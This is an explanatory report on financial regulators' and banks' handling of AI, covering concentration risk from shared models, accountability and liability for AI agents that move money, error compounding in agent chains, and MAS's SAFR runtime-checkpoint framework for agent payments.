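The sector as a whole can be fragile even if every firm manages its suppliers well. Suppose ten banks each lose access to their AI model 1% of the time, or a little over three and a half days a year. They might each use a different model, with independent failures, or all use the same one.

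| Share of the time | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank is down | 1% | 1% |
| At least one bank is down | 9.6% | 1% |
| Three or more banks are down | About 0.01% | 1% |
| All ten banks are down | 0.01¹⁰, or one part in 100 billion billion | 1% |

With independent models, all ten banks would be down at the same time for less than a hundredth of a second in the age of the universe, compared with more than three days every year with a shared model. Each bank's risk and the average number of banks down are the same in both columns. The shared model also results in fewer days when any bank is down.

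The difference matters because banks can normally cover for one another. If one bank's fraud checks stop working, it can hold back payments for a few hours while the rest of the system carries on, but if ten banks' checks stop together, shops and employers may find that nobody's payments are going through. A faulty update from the supplier is harder to spot than an outage. If the updated model misreads a common type of income document, ten banks may turn down the same applicants for weeks, and a person refused by one bank will get the same wrong answer from the next.

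Making each firm responsible for its own suppliers doesn't address this risk. Each bank can assess its supplier correctly, record a 1% risk and draw up a sensible fallback. But if all ten banks have picked the same second supplier, that supplier may collapse under the extra load on the day they all need it. No bank can see the problem from its own records, because it doesn't know its competitors' contingency plans. Banks that buy from ten different software companies may not be safer either, if all ten products run on the same underlying model or in the same cloud.

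PathFin.ai could add to the problem, because a firm that looks for a solution other firms have already used will tend to end up with the same supplier, and the more it trusts the library, the more likely this is. There are no public figures on which models the listed solutions use, so the size of the effect is unknown. It may be small, since many firms would have gone to the same few large suppliers anyway. MAS could also use the library to counter the effect, by showing which model each solution depends on and listing alternatives that run on a different one. The speech recognition model that firms are building with A*STAR through BuildFin.ai would make call centres less dependent on foreign suppliers but more dependent on a single local model.

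The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, examined this problem in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It found that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI, and that patchy data and inconsistent definitions held them back. The report used generative AI as a case study in dependence on a few suppliers. It suggested that authorities track how critical each service is, how concentrated its supply is and how easily firms could replace it, all of which requires information from many firms.

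MAS does not appear to have published a direct reply. The closest it has come is forming a taskforce on cyber and technology risk with the Association of Banks in Singapore in July 2026. Tan reports that the taskforce is meant to strengthen the sector's collective resilience against risks from the most advanced AI models. It is at least a joint effort, though it focuses more on attacks and technical failures than on how many firms buy from the same company. The EU has gone further by giving its financial regulators direct oversight of technology suppliers that they designate as critical.

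The guidelines contain the start of an answer. In the draft, MAS expected an inventory from every firm that uses AI as an integrated part of its business processes, and the final timetable sets a date of October 2027. If MAS collected the supplier and underlying model for each entry, it could see which firms depend on the same ones, which no single bank can see for itself. It would need the entries that ASIFMA most wanted to cut back, those for minor uses and AI within suppliers' services, because a tool that is trivial to each of 200 firms may matter a good deal if all 200 lose it at the same time.

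## Who answers when an AI agent acts

On 23 June 2026, Gay's panel in Zurich discussed who should be responsible when an AI agent sends a mistaken payment. A chatbot that quotes the wrong fee does no harm until a customer relies on the answer, but an agent can send the payment itself, and the money may be gone before anyone checks.

According to GFTN, Ian Phoenix, the FCA's director of digital and intelligence, said the FCA was not writing a new rulebook for agents because it already had the Senior Managers Regime. Under that regime, UK financial firms name a senior person for each main area of the business, and the FCA can fine or ban that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A firm's board and senior managers stay accountable however much autonomy the firm gives an agent, and their accountability does not pass to the model's developer or the regulator. The FCA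 has kept this position since, and its *AI in financial services* (2026) offers firms examples of good and poor practice.

Gay said MAS takes the same stance. However, the FCA has a more direct way to punish an individual manager, because the UK regime is law. Singapore's nearest equivalent is a set of MAS guidelines on individual accountability, in effect since 2021.

The principle is sound. A bank decides whether to deploy an agent, sets its limits and can switch it off, so the bank is best placed to prevent the error. If managers could blame the software, they would have less reason to test it.

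Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the EU's AI Act, said by video that Parliament had voted the week before to delay the Act's duties on high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and some insurance pricing. Those duties apply to the system's developer as well as the firm that uses it. They were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027 for standalone systems and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Benifei called the delay "an implementation window for meaningful compliance" and warned firms not to treat it as a reason to wait. An agent that only pays invoices is not on the Act's high-risk list, so in the EU, too, responsibility for what it does depends mostly on ordinary financial law.

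### Agents that deal with other agents

Gay also said that sophisticated financial firms were telling MAS that their clients now ask "where are your agents, so they can talk to my agents".

If that is right, firms have less control over how quickly they adopt agents. A bank can shelve an agent it built on speculation if the tests go badly, but if its biggest clients already run agents, it may lose business by waiting, or find those agents logging in through a website it designed for people. However, firms that want to deploy agents have good reason to tell their regulator that clients are asking for them, and GFTN reports no figures from Gay on how many clients are.

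The remark also implies that two firms' agents will deal with each other directly. Say an asset manager's agent asks a bank's agent to place S$2 million "until the end of the period". The asset manager needs the money back in 30 days to pay investors, but the bank's agent reads "the period" as the quarter and books the deposit for 90 days. Both agents have stayed within their limits. The asset manager then has to borrow S$2 million for 60 days, and if borrowing costs three percentage points more than the deposit earns, the mistake costs about S$9,900.

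That is a small sum for one client, but the bank's agent could make the same mistake with every client who uses the same phrase that afternoon. The consultancy Deloitte warns that errors between agents can spread across systems before human supervisors spot them. Under the principle that each firm answers for its own agent, both firms are responsible here.

### Three agents at 80%

Phoenix also cited the research firm Gartner's figure that a chain of three agents, each right 80% of the time, is right only 52% of the time. The 52% in GFTN's summary is slightly too high, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 51.2%. The calculation also assumes that every step has to be right for the result to be right, and that an error by one agent doesn't change the next agent's chance of making one.

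The second assumption matters a lot. Each agent gets 20 out of 100 tasks wrong. If the three agents fail on entirely different tasks, 60 go wrong and 40 come out right. If they all fail on the same 20, 80 come out right.

| Assumption | Tasks the chain gets right |
|---|---|
| The agents never fail on the same task | 40% |
| Errors are independent | 51.2% |
| The agents always fail on the same tasks | 80% |
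| Errors are independent, and a check catches and corrects 90% of them at each step | 94.1% |

The last row shows how much checking helps. A check that catches nine errors in ten cuts each agent's error rate from 20% to 2%, which raises the chain's chance of a correct result to 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%. Three agents that run on the same model will tend to get the same documents wrong, which moves that chance towards 80% when nothing checks their work. A checker that runs on the same model would probably get those documents wrong too, and would then catch far fewer than 90% of the errors.

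The 80% figure is an illustration, and no bank should let an agent that unreliable handle payments. For a chain of three agents to get 999 tasks in 1,000 right, each agent must be right about 99.97% of the time.

People checking the steps instead of software can't keep up with the agents. A thousand tasks with three steps each have 3,000 steps, which take 100 hours to check at two minutes a step. If the agents finish the thousand tasks in an hour, the firm needs 100 reviewers. If software passed on only the errors it caught, which are 18% of the steps, and raised no false alarms, the firm would need 18.

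As agents improve, human review becomes easier to staff but harder to do well. Someone who has approved 900 correct payments in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely. Benifei made a related point in Zurich, that oversight is meaningless if the people doing it don't understand the system's data and limits, or when to challenge its output. A firm therefore has to choose which actions its reviewers should examine most closely. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its framework for AI agents, advises organisations to judge an agent's risk by the scope of its actions, whether they can be reversed, and how autonomous it is. By that standard, a transfer to a new payee abroad deserves closer review than a transfer between two of a customer's own accounts.

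### One payment through SAFR

Ten days after the panel, on 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published the white paper Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). "Runtime" means while the agent is working. Under SAFR, every decision an agent makes goes through a checkpoint before it takes effect, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes this as a move away from relying on reviews before launch and monitoring afterwards.

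Suppose a furniture maker lets its bank's AI agent pay supplier invoices. The company has approved a list of suppliers and a limit of S$50,000 per payment. An invoice arrives for S$18,000 of timber, and the agent proposes to pay it.

The agent first fills in a structured record, which SAFR calls the governance envelope, stating what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Here the evidence would be the invoice and the matching order. The payment then passes through the four components that Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* lists. The first, agent identity, confirms that the proposal comes from a registered agent. The controls repository then supplies the applicable rules, including the bank's policies, regulatory requirements and the company's mandate. The disposition engine compares the payment with those rules and picks one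 of four outcomes. The audit log stores the decision in a form that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

The bank writes the rules, so it also decides when a person comes in. It might set them up like this:

| Proposed payment | Outcome | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| S$18,000 to the usual timber supplier | Auto-execute | The bank sends the money |
| S$18,000 to the same supplier, whose account number changed last week | Escalate | An employee phones the supplier before deciding |
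| S$30,000 to the same supplier, its third invoice this week | Observe | The money goes out, and the bank flags the payment for monitoring |
| S$18,000 to a company that is not on the list | Deny | No payment |

For each payment, the log records the proposed action, the rules that applied and the outcome, according to Fintech News Singapore. If the timber supplier complains in March that it was never paid, the bank can look up what the agent proposed in January and why the payment did or didn't go through.

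A bank can install SAFR by building the agent to write the record before each action, or by putting a gateway in front of an existing agent to intercept its requests to other systems. The gateway suits agents from outside suppliers, which the bank may be unable to rebuild. But the record may be less detailed, because the gateway receives the request and not necessarily the reasons behind it.

SAFR deals well with an agent that exceeds its authority, but less well with one that stays within its authority and is wrong. A forged invoice in the name of an approved supplier, for a plausible sum, could pass every check in the table. The bank would then pay a criminal, and the log would record the whole transaction. The bank also decides how much to escalate, and because reviewers cost money, it has a reason to escalate too little.

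Firms also don't have to use SAFR. Baker McKenzie notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate future ones. Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, OCBC and several others contributed use cases, which show that firms can fit SAFR to real work. A bank deciding whether to adopt it would find error rates with and without it more useful.

### Who bears the loss

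If a regulator asks who was in charge of a faulty agent, the position that Phoenix and Gay took supplies a name. A customer who has lost money wants to know who will pay it back, which is a different matter. In June 2026 American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* listed the question of who absorbs the loss as one of two that banks had yet to answer. (The other was how to confirm that an agent has permission to act.)

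That autumn several large US banks began restricting outside AI agents' access to customers' accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reported that Citi does not let these agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms. Bank of America is limiting them while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported similar restrictions at four of the country's biggest banks.

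Customers can still hand over their passwords, so in November banks addressed liability in their terms. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Citi now holds customers responsible for whatever an outside AI tool does with their accounts, even if someone hacks the tool. PNC and Citizens issued similar terms or warnings that week, and *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) also reported the change. Wells Fargo customers have had to answer for their agents' actions, including mistakes, since 24 November, according to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish report that cites the bank's updated agreement.

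The banks have a fair case on ordinary mistakes. The customer chose the agent and gave it instructions, while the bank had no chance to test it and may not know it is dealing with software. Their case on hacking is much weaker. Few customers can judge how well an AI company protects passwords. A bank can spot an odd transfer and hold it, but it has less reason to look for one if it bears none of the loss.

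The banks also have a commercial interest. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. That would benefit customers but cost the banks money. Citi's terms exempt its own agents from the extra liability, so a customer who wants an agent takes on less risk by using Citi's. Citi has a decent reason for the exemption, since it can test and control its own software, but the exemption also gives its product an advantage over rivals.

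These terms may not be enforceable. US federal law caps consumers' losses on electronic transfers they did not authorise, and a contract can't take that protection away. But if a customer gives someone else the means to use the account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop allowing them. Nobody has settled how this applies to an AI agent, or to a thief who steals the password from one. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported in early December that regulators were examining whether the terms are unfair to customers.

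A bank could comply fully with the accountability rule and still write terms like Citi's, under which customers would pay for the errors even though senior managers would answer to the regulator for the bank's controls. Other laws in Singapore or the UK may prevent this.

The rule also doesn't cover how firms should divide a loss. In the case of the S$2 million deposit, MAS could question both the bank and the asset manager about their controls, but that would not settle which of them pays the S$9,900 or whether the bank's model supplier should contribute. Their contracts would probably determine this, and a large model supplier is likely to have capped its liability in its contract. *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), by the US research group FinRegLab, had already called for clearer responsibility among consumers, merchants, financial firms and developers.

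Singapore has written a rule of this kind for one type of fraud. Since December 2024, when a customer loses money to certain phishing scams, the bank bears the loss if it failed in any of its listed duties, such as sending alerts about transactions. If the bank met its duties but the telecom company did not, the telecom company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. A similar list for agents could include checking the agent's identity and enforcing its mandate, and SAFR's log would supply much of the evidence. The hard part would be deciding whether the customer should bear the loss when the companies have met their duties, because a customer whose agent misread an instruction may have done nothing wrong either.

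### Singapore's mission on agent transactions

On 18 November 2026 Gan, the chairman of MAS, announced three national AI missions for finance, including one to let agents make transactions safely for users. Chiang (2026), in *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime*, reports that he said institutions and enterprises remain accountable for actions taken on their behalf. Gan's statement goes further than Gay's reported remarks in Zurich because it covers ordinary companies that use agents as well as the financial firms that MAS regulates. The furniture maker, for example, would have to answer for the mandate it set. Chiang does not mention consumers when reporting this point.

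Chia raised the gap himself the next day, according to Timothy Goh's report in *The Straits Times*, asking: "If agents transact incorrectly or beyond their instruction, who bears responsibility?" He did not answer directly, but he announced two projects that would make the question easier to answer.

The first is a "know your agent" protocol, part of SAFR's next phase. A bank can register its own agents but not every agent its customers might send. The protocol would let the bank identify an agent and learn whom it represents, what it is authorized to do, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The bank could then set terms for the agent and give it its own secure channel, so customers would no longer have to share passwords. The bank could also tell a customer's agent from a thief much more easily, which would remove one of the better arguments for terms like Citi's.

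The second is a sandbox, run with the Future of Finance Institute, that combines agents with programmable money, digital money that moves only when set conditions are met. In one trial, an agent would watch a company's cash and upcoming bills, decide when to move funds, and move them using tokenised deposits (bank deposits held as digital tokens). The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would set the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction. In the other trial, customers' agents would make payments with tokenised deposits or stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the US dollar.

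Conditions built into the money are a useful second barrier. If the furniture maker's tokens could go only to approved suppliers, an agent that malfunctioned or was hacked could not send them anywhere else. The agent would still pay the forged invoice if the criminal had taken over an approved supplier's account. Neither Gan nor Chia is reported to have announced a rule for sharing such losses, so the banks in the sandbox will probably have to write one into their terms before the first live payment.
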